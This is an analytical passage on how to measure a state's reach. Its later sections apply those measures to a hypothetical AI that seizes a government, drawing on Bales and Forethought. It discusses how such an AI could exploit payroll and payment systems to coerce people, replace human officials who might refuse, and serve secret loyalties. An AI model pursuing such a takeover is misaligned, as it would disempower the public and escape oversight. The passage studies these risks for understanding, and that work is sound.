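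Cadastral records can also understate a state's reach. England gets credit for Domesday Book but little for its later system of recording property through deeds and court decisions, because the deeds did not describe the plots. Yet D'Arcy and colleagues accept that this system protected property well. A cadastre can also overstate reach, because a state can acquire one without having the surveyors to make it. Vom Hau and colleagues mention the example of Mexico under Porfirio Díaz, who dominated the country's politics from 1876 to 1911. The government got much of the country surveyed by giving private firms a share of the land, so the whole survey cannot be credited to the state's own reach.

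### What people's ages reveal

Another measure relies on whether people know their age. Lee and Zhang (2013) argue in *The Art of Counting the Governed* that people need an exact age mainly for dealing with the state, which uses it to decide who may vote, marry, start school or join the army. The state also issues the documents that help people remember their age.

Russia conquered Central Asia in the later nineteenth century, but the tsar's administrators largely left local law and custom alone. In the 1920s the Soviet government required couples to register their marriages and prove their ages. Muslim men tended to keep marrying privately before a mullah and did not report their children's births. Decades after the conquest, officials could not enforce the marriage laws outside the main towns.

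People who don't know their age tend to guess a round number, so a census of such people shows too many aged 30, 35 or 40. If 100 people all know their ages, about ten of the ages they report should end in each digit from 0 to 9.

| Last digit of reported age | People expected | People reporting it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| 5 | 10 | 19 | +9 |
| Each of the other eight | 10 | 7 | −3 |

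Adding the differences without their signs and halving the total gives the index:

(15 + 9 + 8 × 3) ÷ 2 = 24

At least 24 of the 100 people must have given an age with the wrong last digit. Halving avoids counting each person twice, once at the digit they should have given and once at the digit they gave. The index runs from 0 to 90, and it is 90 if every age ends in the same digit.

In a real census, there are normally more people aged 20 than 29 because some people die in between, so a count of final digits that starts at age 20 will show too many ages ending in 0 even if everyone reports their age accurately. The demographer Robert Myers solved this in 1940 by repeating the count from each starting age from 20 to 29 and adding the results.

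Lee and Zhang applied his method to 250 observations from censuses in 84 countries. Switzerland scored 0.15 in 2000, France 0.32 in 2006 and Sierra Leone 22 in 2004. To check what the index measured, they compared it with other signs of contact with the state. Across 49 countries, its correlation with the share of young children whose births had been registered was −0.72, or −0.67 after they controlled for national income. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none.) The evidence from identity documents was weaker. It covered only 23 countries, and the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.35 after they controlled for income. The lower figure is not significant at the usual 5% level.

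The index can fail to detect widespread ignorance of age. Suppose 50 people in their twenties, five at each age, all report an odd age, while 50 in their thirties all report an even one. Every final digit then appears ten times and the index is 0, although half of these people have given the wrong age.

Census-takers can also make up the ages of people they never visited, or get a local person to supply them, as happened in parts of Nepal in 1961. This may not matter much for measuring reach, since officials' unwillingness to walk to a village is also a sign that the state has trouble reaching it.

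A larger difficulty for judging a conqueror is that people usually learn their ages when young, so the first census after a conquest would mostly reflect what the defeated state had done. An observer would have to look at people born since the conquest, which might mean waiting twenty years.

### Statistical offices and the combined index

Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, measured whether states had institutions for producing information, not how good that information was. Their index of "information capacity" covers 85 states from 1789 onwards and is based on whether each state had a regular census, a civil register (of births, marriages and deaths), a population register, a statistical agency and a statistical yearbook.

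Their index covers a much longer period than most others, but such institutions can be quite small. The first statistical offices in Argentina and Chile employed only a handful of people, according to vom Hau and colleagues. Provincial administrators did much of the collecting, and the Catholic Church already had records of births and deaths. Officials may also alter the numbers as they report them to their superiors. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) recommends separating a state's ability to gather information from the distortion its own bureaucracy then introduces.

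Hanson and Sigman combined 21 indicators of a state's ability to tax, coerce and administer, covering up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015. They assumed that each indicator partly reflects an underlying quality that nobody can observe directly:

Indicator = constant + weight × state capacity + error

A computer then estimated the weights and the level of capacity that best fitted all the indicators together. This method works even with missing data, and half of the country-years had 12 indicators or fewer.

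| Indicator | Correlation with the combined score |
|---|---|
| World Bank rating of statistical systems | 0.83 |
| Total tax as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Information-capacity index | 0.66 |
| Frequency of censuses | 0.59 |
| Income taxes as a share of all taxes | 0.57 |
| Police officers per 1,000 people | 0.03 |
| Trade taxes as a share of all taxes | −0.67 |

The tax figures support looking at the mix of taxes as well as the total. The police figure suggests that the size of a conqueror's garrison is a poor measure of whether it governs, since weak governments and governments at war often recruit heavily.

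Measures that Hanson and Sigman had left out of their capacity index also agreed with it. A measure of age-heaping, the tendency to report ages in round numbers, had a correlation of −0.74 with the index. Economists had also posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries, and about 60% were returned. The world's states span about five points on the capacity index, and each extra point was associated with a return rate 21 percentage points higher, allowing for income.

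Hanson and Sigman also tested whether the data would yield separate scores for taxing, coercing and administering, but their calculations did not converge when they tried to estimate more than one score. They took this as support for their expectation that the three abilities depend on each other in practice. This seems to contradict Soifer's warning against assuming that a state able to tax can also coerce. But an earlier version of their work, which Soifer cites, had identified six distinct aspects of state capacity, so the result probably depends on the method and the choice of indicators. Abilities that usually go together across the world may also diverge in a particular country, as in late colonial Mexico, where the Crown centralised taxes and weakened rural policing.

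Several of the 21 indicators are also expert ratings. Kurtz and Schrank criticise this reliance on perceptions, and Lee and Zhang suspect that experts rate a country's institutions more highly because the country is rich.

### Large receipts, little reach

A government funded by customs duties needs officials only at its main ports. Assessing the duty can also be simple. For some of the nineteenth century, Colombia charged duty by weight, so its officials did not have to know what the goods were worth. From 1905, American-appointed officials collected the customs of the Dominican Republic without having to govern anyone inland. They passed 45% to the Dominican government and set the rest aside for foreign creditors.

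Oil brings in even more money from even fewer places. After 2014, rival governments and militias divided Libya, but the central bank in Tripoli kept receiving oil revenue and paying public salaries on both sides. Hanson and Sigman list Libya among the countries whose state capacity fell most between 1975 and 2015.

Easy revenue can also shrink a ruler's reach. Sánchez de la Sierra found that the armed groups that moved to eastern Congo's coltan mines during the boom of 2000 dismantled the tax offices and courts they had run in the villages where miners' families lived. Each group had limited manpower and could now earn more by guarding a mine than by taxing households. Its income rose while its dealings with the villagers declined, so anyone measuring its strength by revenue would have wrongly concluded that it was becoming more like a state.

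### Small receipts, great reach

Chile is Soifer's example of the opposite error. Its government cut taxes drastically after the 1973 coup because the new rulers wanted a smaller state, and he sees no sign that it had lost the ability to collect them. He thinks the Chilean state can act effectively across almost all its territory. A measure that included welfare spending or economic regulation would wrongly group it with weak states.

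Revenue also depends on how much money a ruler needs. *The Great Revenue Divergence* distinguishes theories about the need for revenue, often because of foreign wars, from theories about the ability to collect it, and argues that neither kind is enough alone. A conqueror at peace may tax lightly to win people over, as the Romans apparently did on private land in Egypt.

A tax register can often show whether a ruler collected little by choice or because he was too weak to collect more. Henry I of England collected little more than half of the geld he demanded in 1129–30, but his clerks had recorded whom he had excused and how much each of them would have owed. A ruler whose administration no longer reached these taxpayers could not have produced that list. Soifer suggests a modern equivalent, the share of people who work in the formal economy, which indicates how many people the government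 could tax if it chose to.

### Averages that hide whole regions

In 1902 the government of Peru took a census of school-age children. It reported covering 90% of them and 75% of the country's territory, but officials had entirely missed the Amazonian province of Ucayali and fifteen other districts. In more than 80% of the country's 745 districts, they had no figures for at least one community. Many people in the same region could not vote in the 2006 election because they had no identity cards.

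Soifer would correct for this by scoring each district separately and weighting each score by the district's population multiplied by its area. For example, a country might have two districts, a capital region and a forest. The state works perfectly in the capital region, which has 900,000 people on 10,000 square kilometres, and is absent from the forest, which has 100,000 people on 90,000 square kilometres.

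| Way of averaging | National score |
|---|---|
| By population | 0.9 |
| By area | 0.1 |
| By population × area | 0.5 |

He then lowers the score of countries where the state's presence is uneven by dividing it by one plus the variance, a measure of how much the districts differ. In this example the score falls from 0.5 to 0.47. But his formula calculates the variance after multiplying each district's score by its weight. In a country with hundreds of districts, each weight is tiny, so the penalty would nearly disappear. Using the unweighted scores would avoid this and give 0.4 in the example.

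Local figures can also show how much a state spends to collect taxes. Magiya (2021) compared local revenues across the late Ottoman Empire and found that the state spent more per unit of revenue in places that were more diverse or where people differed more from the empire's dominant group. If a ruler spends 10 coins to raise 100 in one district and 40 to raise 100 in another, the receipts are identical but the ruler's control of the second district is probably weaker. Collection costs are useful for studying conquerors because they often differ in language and religion from nearly everyone they rule. High costs don't always mean weak control, however, since a ruler who has just opened new tax offices will also have them.

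### Two collectors in one village

All these measures assume that only one state is collecting taxes. In parts of eastern Congo, a trader may pay both the government and an armed group. One such group, the NDC-R, whose village censuses and poll tax resemble those of a small state, also charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the government's. It gave taxpayers tokens like those used under Belgian colonial rule, charged tolls and fees for mining permits, and ran monopolies in beer, spirits and cigarettes. An intelligence agency watched for arriving traders so that the group could tax them.

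Suppose a shopkeeper pays 10 francs to the state and 10 to a rival group. The treasury's accounts would show a taxpayer in good standing, and so would the group's. Neither set of accounts would show that a rival exists, or which side the shopkeeper would obey if their orders conflicted.

People in official uniform don't always collect taxes for the state. Members of the Congolese army carried out much of the illegal taxation that Sánchez de la Sierra recorded during the gold boom, and they collected it for themselves. A household survey might record these payments as going to the state, although the treasury never received them.

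Registers can mislead in the same way. Another militia in eastern Congo called its mining area the United States of America, gave newcomers identity cards and told them that they had left Congo. Soifer notes that rebels as well as states may have infrastructural power, so a well-kept list of villagers shows that someone can find them, who may not be the recognised government.

How a group collects revenue may reveal more about whether it governs than how much it collects. If it switches from taxing to pillaging, as the militia that Henn and colleagues studied did, a district's payments could stay level for a year even though they no longer indicated that the group governed there.

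For Afghanistan, the counterinsurgency adviser David Kilcullen proposed using government officials' willingness to sleep in the districts they served as an indicator, which requires no accounts. An official who collects taxes by day but leaves before dark probably shares control of the district with someone else.

### Do revenue and registration keep a regime in power?

Registers and taxes may also help a conqueror survive. Slater and Fenner argue that authoritarian regimes last mainly because of state power, and that parties, elections and parliaments matter less. In their account, the state keeps a regime in power by coercing rivals, extracting revenue, registering citizens and making people dependent on the state. The police can find an opponent more easily if they have his address, and a civil servant risks his salary and pension by joining a revolt.

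Lee and Zhang offer some support, finding that civil wars were less likely to begin in countries where people knew their ages better, even after allowing for economic conditions. But earlier fighting could partly explain the connection if it had closed schools and register offices.

Slater and Fenner distinguish a regime from the state it runs. This limits how far their argument can help a conqueror, because a working tax office strengthens whoever controls it. The princes of Moscow inherited the means of collecting the Mongols' tribute, and French tax offices that had raised money for the Germans in July 1944 were working for a liberated France by the autumn. Registration makes a regime harder to overthrow from below, but it also makes the country more valuable to an outside rival or an ambitious general.

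They also say that durability means more than lasting a long time. A regime that nobody has challenged may survive for decades without being strong. Revenue that continues through a failed harvest or a disputed succession is therefore better evidence of strength than the same revenue in a quiet period. However, Bengal's collections in 1771 show that a ruler can also keep revenue coming in during a crisis by ruining the taxpayers.

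### Does Mann's concept need revising?

*Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* argues that Mann's concept needs re-evaluation now that states compete through trade, technology and investment. Stokols and Kollar (2025) suggest a possible reason in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, which uses Thailand and Taiwan to argue that a state's infrastructural power depends on key domestic firms. An article on the website PPESydney suggests another, describing how American companies that own valuable patents and brands move profits and production abroad, which weakens their government's power at home.

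*State Capacity as Power* (2016) points out that Mann never clearly defined power itself, and separates a state's resources from its policies and the power that results.

The concept of infrastructural power can accommodate states' dependence on firms, since Mann's revised version already described power that works through groups in society. States relied on zamindars and encomenderos long before they relied on chip makers. But a large firm can move its most valuable property out of the territory, whereas a zamindar could not move his fields. A government may know every employee of such a firm and tax their wages while most of the profit appears in another country's accounts. The phrase "throughout its territory" therefore no longer fully describes where a state needs to reach. Measuring that reach means treating profits separately from wages and land, and treating a fall in company tax as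 weak evidence that officials have lost touch with the population.

### Combining the indicators

Soifer built his scheme to compare Latin American countries, and he advises researchers to design measures for their own cases before turning to an existing index. His advice also applies to judging whether a conqueror governs, because existing indices mostly describe whole countries and few go back before 1960. A few questions about each district would be less prone to error.

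| Question to ask in each district | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| How many named households and firms paid a general tax last year, leaving out customs, mines and lump sums? | Taking easy revenue for reach |
| If few of them paid, can officials say who was excused and what they would have owed? | Taking restraint for weakness |
| If somebody recounts a few villages, what share of the people found there are on the register? | Trusting an old or invented list |
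| Who else collects there, and do the ruler's officials sleep there? | Missing a rival |
| Can the ruler change the rate and replace the collectors without losing the revenue? | Crediting the ruler with somebody else's administration |

Asking the last question would have singled out occupied France, where the Germans could set the total revenue but had nobody to replace the French officials who collected it.

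Researchers should combine scores for security, administration and extraction within each district before calculating a national figure. Soifer instead calculates a national score for each, multiplies the three, and treats the result as the share of population and territory that the state capably controls. This is safe only if the three vary independently of one another across districts, and they seldom do.

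Suppose that 70% of people live in districts with an accurate register, 60% in districts that pay a general tax and 80% in districts with no rival collector. If the three results are independent, multiplying the percentages shows that 34% of people live in districts that pass all three tests. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the share is 60%, and if they overlap as little as possible, it is 10%. The national percentages are the same in every case, so only district figures can show how much of the country the conqueror governs.

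## What governing would mean for an AI that seized institutions

The kings, companies and states that conquered territory all ruled through people. Some researchers take seriously the possibility that an AI system might one day seize power, and such a system might not need people to rule. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. But if an AI did take over a ministry or a government, people would need to know how much it controlled, and they could make the same mistakes observers have made about human conquerors.

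### Title, compliance and enforcement

A report that an AI "controls the tax office" could mean three different things. The AI might have title, meaning it holds an office or the passwords and electronic signatures that go with one. It might have compliance, meaning officials and computer systems carry out its orders. Or it might have enforcement, meaning its orders take effect even when people refuse to co-operate.

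| Condition | Historical test | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Who holds the capital, the seal or the grant? | Spain claimed Peru in the 1540s, but its own settlers killed the viceroy |
| Compliance | Does a general tax arrive regularly from registered people, and do receipts change when the ruler changes the rate? | William's geld in south-west England in 1086 |
| Enforcement | What happens to revenue when the collectors or the payers stop? | The occupiers of the Ruhr got little coal for months in 1923 |

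Title is the easiest condition to check, but it is the weakest evidence that a conqueror governs. In a modern office it brings some compliance, because a computer will carry out instructions from anyone with the right credentials, whereas a man with a stolen royal seal still had to convince a sheriff. But people can cancel credentials and reverse payments once they notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Such access is not government, because an intruder can read or alter records without anyone obeying it.

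Enforcement is the hardest to observe. As long as nobody refuses, a ruler who could override a refusal receives the same revenue as one who could not. No human ruler has been able to enforce every order either, since soldiers and policemen can also refuse. A more useful measure is how many people would have to refuse, and for how long, before orders stopped taking effect. In the Ruhr, it took most of the officials and railwaymen, refusing for as long as the German government could afford to support them.

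### What a usurper would inherit

William I had to wait nearly twenty years, and win over his barons, before he knew what each manor in England was worth. A usurper in a rich country today would find most of the equivalent information already on file. The state has registers of people, land, companies and vehicles, and it receives new data on wages every payday.

It can also collect tax in a way William could not, through withholding at source. Employers deduct income tax from wages and send it to the treasury, so most employees never handle the money. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of the wage income that employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. Digital payments also remove the need to carry money in leather bags on packhorses. If a new ruler raised the tax on wages by one percentage point, payroll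 software could apply the change to millions of people the following month.

The state also pays pensions, benefits and public salaries, which gives whoever runs the payment system a threat that most earlier conquerors could not make. Liberman argued that people in industrial economies co-operate with an occupier because they depend on wages and rations that it can cut off. An AI that ran the payment system could stop payments to a particular person without sending soldiers.

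All this suggests that an AI could go from holding formal title to being obeyed in weeks. But it also makes revenue weaker evidence of governing in the early months, because payroll departments would keep sending money under their standing instructions even if nobody at the centre was governing. Libya's central bank similarly kept receiving oil revenue while rival governments fought over the country. Better evidence would be money that the old government would not have received, such as the first payment of a new and unpopular tax.

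### The people in the middle

The reply to the argument from speed is that a modern state still depends on people to carry out its rule. Withholding tax at source makes employers intermediaries. Suppose a country has 10 million employees, half of whom work for the 2,000 largest employers. A new ruler can keep taxing those 5 million people as long as 2,000 payroll offices keep working. But if the firms hold the money back, the tax on half of all employees stops within a month. Collecting tax through so few employers therefore speeds up both a takeover and a refusal.

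People who are afraid to refuse an order can still delay it. An official can ask for the order in writing, pass it to the lawyers, or wait for a court to rule on it. Such delay carries little risk for the official and may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary caution.

People can also falsify records, as Russian peasants did when they registered consolidated farms but went on ploughing their old strips. An AI that knew a country only through its databases could be deceived in the same way. It would see the wage an employer reported but not the cash the employer paid off the books.

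An AI could probably detect much of this. It could make thousands of comparisons at once like the one officials in Mexico made between silver and mercury. For example, it could check a restaurant's declared sales against its card payments, deliveries and electricity use. But a comparison helps only if the two records are independent. If the restaurant buys its food for cash from a farmer who also keeps no accounts, both records will be wrong in the same direction.

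The weight the reply deserves depends on whether people would use their power to refuse. Vichy's officials mostly kept working, so being able to refuse doesn't guarantee that anyone will. An AI might meet more resistance than a human conqueror because few people would feel loyal to it. It might also meet less, because it could leave everyone's job and salary alone and ask for nothing unusual until later.

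### Replacing the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens to this human check as AI improves. It notes that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and a workforce to produce things, and each of these groups can refuse. AI systems that could do all of this work, and were loyal to a single person, would remove that dependence. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because the ruler could replace the strikers with AI. The ruler could eventually replace the coup's human supporters too.

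Forethought's report is mostly about human usurpers, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company. It also considers that such a person might unknowingly rely on AI systems with goals of their own, in which case the coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. The replacement argument applies to an AI ruler too, but it then also requires the AI workers to be loyal to that AI rather than to the law, their makers or whoever installed them.

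Numbers would not be the main difficulty. Forethought estimates that if AI systems matched the efficiency of the human brain, a leading AI project in 2030 could run between 1 and 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person:

1 to 10 billion copies × 5 = the working hours of 5 to 50 billion people

Germany had nobody to replace the French officials in occupied France, but an AI with even a small fraction of Forethought's billions would have plenty of clerks.

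An AI would find it harder to replace people who do physical work, such as inspecting warehouses, seizing debtors' lorries or guarding data centres. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production, but adds that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. AI agents have taken on far more office work since the report appeared in April 2025, but that does not show whether they could police a hostile town.

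During a changeover to automation, the ruler still needs the people it is about to replace. That is when they have the strongest reason to refuse to cooperate, because their refusal would still hurt the ruler. But they might not recognize the changeover, since each office could mistake its own automation for an ordinary attempt to save money.

Forethought expects competition to push companies and armed forces towards automation, and expects governments to automate partly to improve services. Most of this automation may therefore happen under legitimate governments, years before anyone tries to seize them. A usurper would then often inherit an administration with few people in it, just as the Normans inherited the geld lists. This would greatly weaken the objection that a government's reach depends on people.

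An automated administration would not necessarily obey just anybody. Forethought expects pressure to make government AI follow the law as well as its leaders' instructions, and proposes that armed forces buy their AI from several independent suppliers. If those measures worked, AI officials might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than human officials, whose families can be threatened. So the counter-reply is strongest against a government whose automated systems put the leader's instructions first, and much weaker if they put the law first.

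### Would copies of one system keep the proceeds?

Mann thought that agrarian empires lost reach because their agents kept "disappearing" into society with the state's resources. A tax administration staffed by copies of one AI system might seem to escape this problem, because a copy has no children to provide for, no home district to retire to, and no need for a salary.

Copies would also be cheap to replace. In the worked example of Mexican tribute collectors, replacing a man cost 200 pesos, so threatening to dismiss him paid only if the ruler's information was right at least 84% of the time. If replacing a collector cost 2 pesos, the threat would pay even with information that was right only 60% of the time:

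5.4 pesos saved on bonuses − (0.2 × 0.4 × 2 pesos) = about 5.2 pesos a year

On these figures, a ruler with cheap replacements could govern directly in districts that a human ruler would have left to an intermediary.

But the calculation assumes that the collector wants to keep the post. The threat of dismissal would not deter a copy that does not care about keeping it, so the ruler would have to rely on whatever aims the copy's training and instructions had given it. If a copy fails because of a flaw in the system, its replacement will have the same flaw.

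Identical copies may not have identical interests. Suppose the ruler tells each copy to maximise the revenue of its own district. Even with no relatives to favour, each copy then has a reason to claim taxpayers who belong to the next district, and to understate what its own district could pay to get an easier target. Whether copies would behave this way depends on whether they are pursuing one shared result or each trying to succeed at a separate task, and they could do either with the same underlying model.

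Copying also changes the pattern of losses. If 10,000 human collectors each have an independent 2% chance in any year of keeping what they collect, about 200 of them will steal and the treasury will lose about 2% of its revenue almost every year. If the collectors are instead 10,000 copies of one AI, with a 2% chance in any year that a shared fault makes all of them divert the money, the treasury will lose nothing in most years but a full year's revenue about twice a century on average.

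The average loss is the same, but the second ruler has less warning. A human ruler can detect theft by comparing a thief's district with an honest man's, but this doesn't work when every district goes wrong together. Forethought makes a related point about secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that covertly serve someone other than their apparent master. An entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so all the diverted proceeds might go to one person.

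Copies would at best solve the problem of agents who cheat the ruler. They would do much less about taxpayers who deceive the agents.

### What tax authorities let computers decide

Tax authorities use AI mainly to choose which returns to audit, detect false refund claims, match records from different sources and answer routine questions. It can also help them find things to tax. In a trial that became public in 2022, the French tax authority used software to search aerial photographs of nine departments and found more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, which raise the taxable value of a house. The software flags possible pools, and an official checks each one before the owner receives a bill.

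Whether a person or a computer makes the final decision depends on the kind of decision. In Germany, section 155 of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated free-text box on the return. US law generally requires a supervisor to approve a tax penalty in writing, but it exempts some penalties, including those a computer calculates automatically. Neither law depends on AI, since a computer can work out a routine assessment from fixed rules. People still make more of the decisions that involve judgement or force, such as whether a taxpayer lied and whether to seize property.

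An official who is required to make a decision may still have little influence over it. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent those with high scores to an official for review. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why the model had given a high score. They could overrule the model but had little basis for doing so.

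The check also costs money. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that, according to an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, the department could not keep a person involved in its AI systems' work after losing staff. Tax offices lose staff too, so a government could give up human decisions through successive budget cuts without ever deciding that AI should govern.

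An AI that seized a tax office would find routine assessment the easiest part to control and collecting from someone who disputes the bill the hardest. A disputed collection may pass through an appeals office, a court, a bank and a bailiff, and people can still stop it at every stage.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a political title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named a bot called Diella a minister. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), Diella was to manage and award all the public tenders through which the government hires private companies. Awarding tenders is spending rather than taxing, but a minister who decided every contract would have great influence over business.

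Rama argued for appointing Diella by pointing to the problem of agents who keep the proceeds. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes him as saying that Diella needs no pay, has no personal interests and "has no cousins", because cousins are a big issue in Albania.

A month later, Diella's visible work was more modest. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) describes a smiling avatar that greeted users of the government's online services with simple answers. In a May policy brief for the European Movement in Albania, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) argued that the government's ambition had outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needed.

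The government's statements support her. At a press conference in about June 2026, which the Albanian Council of Ministers has published in English, Rama announced that experts had drafted 450 pages of technical specifications and that the World Bank had just approved them. The government was now ready to start building the system for awarding tenders, so it did not yet exist nine months after the appointment.

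Under the plan, Diella would draw data about businesses from more than 40 digital registries, so companies would no longer have to collect paperwork and officials could not tamper with it. It would also help to draft specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids. Every step would leave a record, and anyone with a complaint could have the whole process reviewed by hand. If the system works as described, it would give the central government a much clearer view of who bids for what.

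In another statement, the Albanian Council of Ministers says that the responsible commission will continue to make the final decision, using the information that Diella provides. The timetable has lengthened. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, announced a goal of bringing AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

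On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that AI will analyse risk. The summary in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* says that technology will support every link in the process while decision-making remains human. The government still uses the title of minister, and 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci* describes a video message in which "Minister Diella" introduced the model. Diella's practical job had grown a little by then. Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* reports that it was helping people find services and complete forms on the government portal, where Rama said 19 services had become easier to use.

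Diella therefore has title, but nobody has demonstrated compliance, and the question of enforcement does not arise. A fair test of compliance would be whether officials carried out a contract that Diella had awarded to one company when they preferred another. Under the government's stated plan this should never happen, because the commission decides. The larger change in Albania so far is in which people run tenders. Rama said in the same press conference that this work has moved from ministries to a specialised purchasing body.

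Rama's point about cousins is also in doubt. In September 2026 ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation concerns people at the agency and does not show that anyone tampered with Diella. But the people who build an AI, choose its data and maintain its software may have relatives, even though the AI has none.

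### Power over people and power to achieve ends

Title, compliance and enforcement describe the ruler's position but not what the ruled have lost, which is the main subject of Bales's paper. He distinguishes two meanings of power. An agent has power over others if it can get them to do what they otherwise would not. It has power to achieve ends if it can do a broad range of things, whether or not anybody obeys it.

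Historical rulers could rarely get much power to achieve ends without power over people. A king who wanted a castle needed power over the peasants who paid for it and the masons who built it. Taxation turned power over people into power to achieve ends, which is why revenue could serve as a test of government. Mann's infrastructural power involves both kinds, since a state carries out its decisions by getting people to act.

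The two kinds of power also affect other people differently. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses something, but a party can gain power to achieve ends without anyone else losing anything. Bales gives the example of a researcher who becomes rich and influential by developing a cure for cancer, which also leaves patients able to do more. Because the power that is useful for almost any goal is power to achieve ends, he concludes that a simple argument for AI disempowering humanity fails. According to that argument, AI systems would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and this must leave humans with less.

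Something more has to happen before a powerful AI disempowers people, and Bales describes three forms that the loss could take.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who sets the team's training with the players' consent has power over them but does not dominate them. Some philosophers hold that the ability to control people illegitimately is domination even if nobody uses it. On that view, an AI that could enforce its orders could dominate a country without giving an unwelcome one. Bales focuses on cases in which the AI uses its power, because he thinks the argument about mere ability is fairly clear.

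*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things they find meaningful. It can vary independently of who rules. The East India Company's takeover in Bengal probably changed little for most peasants at first, but the charge that famine survivors had to pay for their dead neighbours must have left many of them unable to recover.

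*Disenfranchisement* means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over how civilisation develops. No earlier conquest caused this, because the conquerors were human, and even a world dictator's whims would count as human influence in Bales's sense. An AI takeover could therefore involve a kind of loss that has no historical example and that tests based on revenue and registers were not designed to detect.

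An AI that seized a government might cause one of these losses without the others. Bales thinks much depends on the scope of its goals. A system that aims to finish a limited task soon has little reason to reorganise people's lives or direct the future of civilisation, whereas one whose goals cover long periods and vast resources might treat even minor human interference as a threat. Bales leaves open whether AI systems will develop such far-reaching goals. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

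He also doubts that an AI would always want power over people. It might want that power to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down. But force is risky if people can retaliate, especially with the help of other AI systems, so trade might serve it better. An AI that simply paid people to work might not disempower them much, although it could also use its wealth to pressure them. This might at first resemble the Spanish Crown's dealings with its settlers, in which the Crown tolerated an unfavourable bargain because fighting would have been worse.

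The incentive to control people also depends on how capable the AI is. A weak system cannot control them, and a very strong one, with its own means of production, might neither need human labour nor fear human resistance. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone, when an AI ruler would need people enough to count them, give them orders and perhaps tax them. But Bales acknowledges that the zone may not exist, because any system able to control a whole population might already be able to do without it.

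## When a ruler does not need its subjects' taxes

An AI strong enough to do without human labour would have no obvious reason to tax anyone. This is a problem for the revenue test, which assumes that rulers want what their subjects produce. A ruler that collects a general tax every year must both want the money and be able to collect it. If there is no regular revenue, the ruler lacks the motive, the ability or both. With human conquerors it was usually easy to tell which. Spain collected little regular tribute from Peru in the 1540s, but the king clearly still wanted silver, so he must have lacked the ability to collect it.

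Automated production would remove the motive in two stages. At first the ruler would still need people's work but could pay for it out of its own earnings, as an oil state does. Later its machines would also do the work, including making and repairing more machines, so the ruler would no longer need to buy anything from people.

Even the first stage would greatly weaken the subjects' position. Suppose they pay 300 coins a year in tax. If half of them refuse to pay, a ruler with no other income loses 50% of its revenue. If the ruler also makes 9,700 coins a year from its own factories, the same refusal costs it 150 coins out of 10,000, or 1.5%.

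A ruler that had stopped taxing people might treat them in very different ways, and its tax receipts would be the same in each case.

| What the ruler does | Tax collected | Likely state of its registers |
|---|---|---|
| Controls people, for example to stop them shutting it down | None | Complete and current, because it has to find them |
| Ignores them | None | Out of date or abandoned |
| Displaces them to get land, water or energy | None | Good for land, perhaps poor for people |

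Some human conquerors have had little need for their subjects' taxes. European settlers in Australia and much of North America mostly wanted land rather than taxpayers, so a historian who judged their control by the revenue they collected from the original inhabitants would badly underestimate it.

Registers could remain useful evidence after taxes had gone, especially if the ruler paid people an income and so needed a list of recipients. People hide from a tax register but ask to join a payment register, so an observer would have to look for dead and invented names instead of missing ones.

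### Why the need for taxpayers has protected them

Governments could stop needing their taxpayers without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they would stop working without human labour and thought. Labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Their other main premise is that AI may become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all of these roles.

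The argument is that people lose influence over a government that no longer depends on them. A government that lives on its people's earnings gains by educating them, and it has to keep most of them willing to pay, because no state can coerce every taxpayer all the time. It also needs them as officials and soldiers. If it lives on taxes on AI profits instead, it gains less revenue from educating people and risks less by ignoring their complaints.

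Redistribution would not solve this. If the government taxed the AI companies and paid everybody an income, people could live comfortably, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost economic power would have to rely on politics to protect them.

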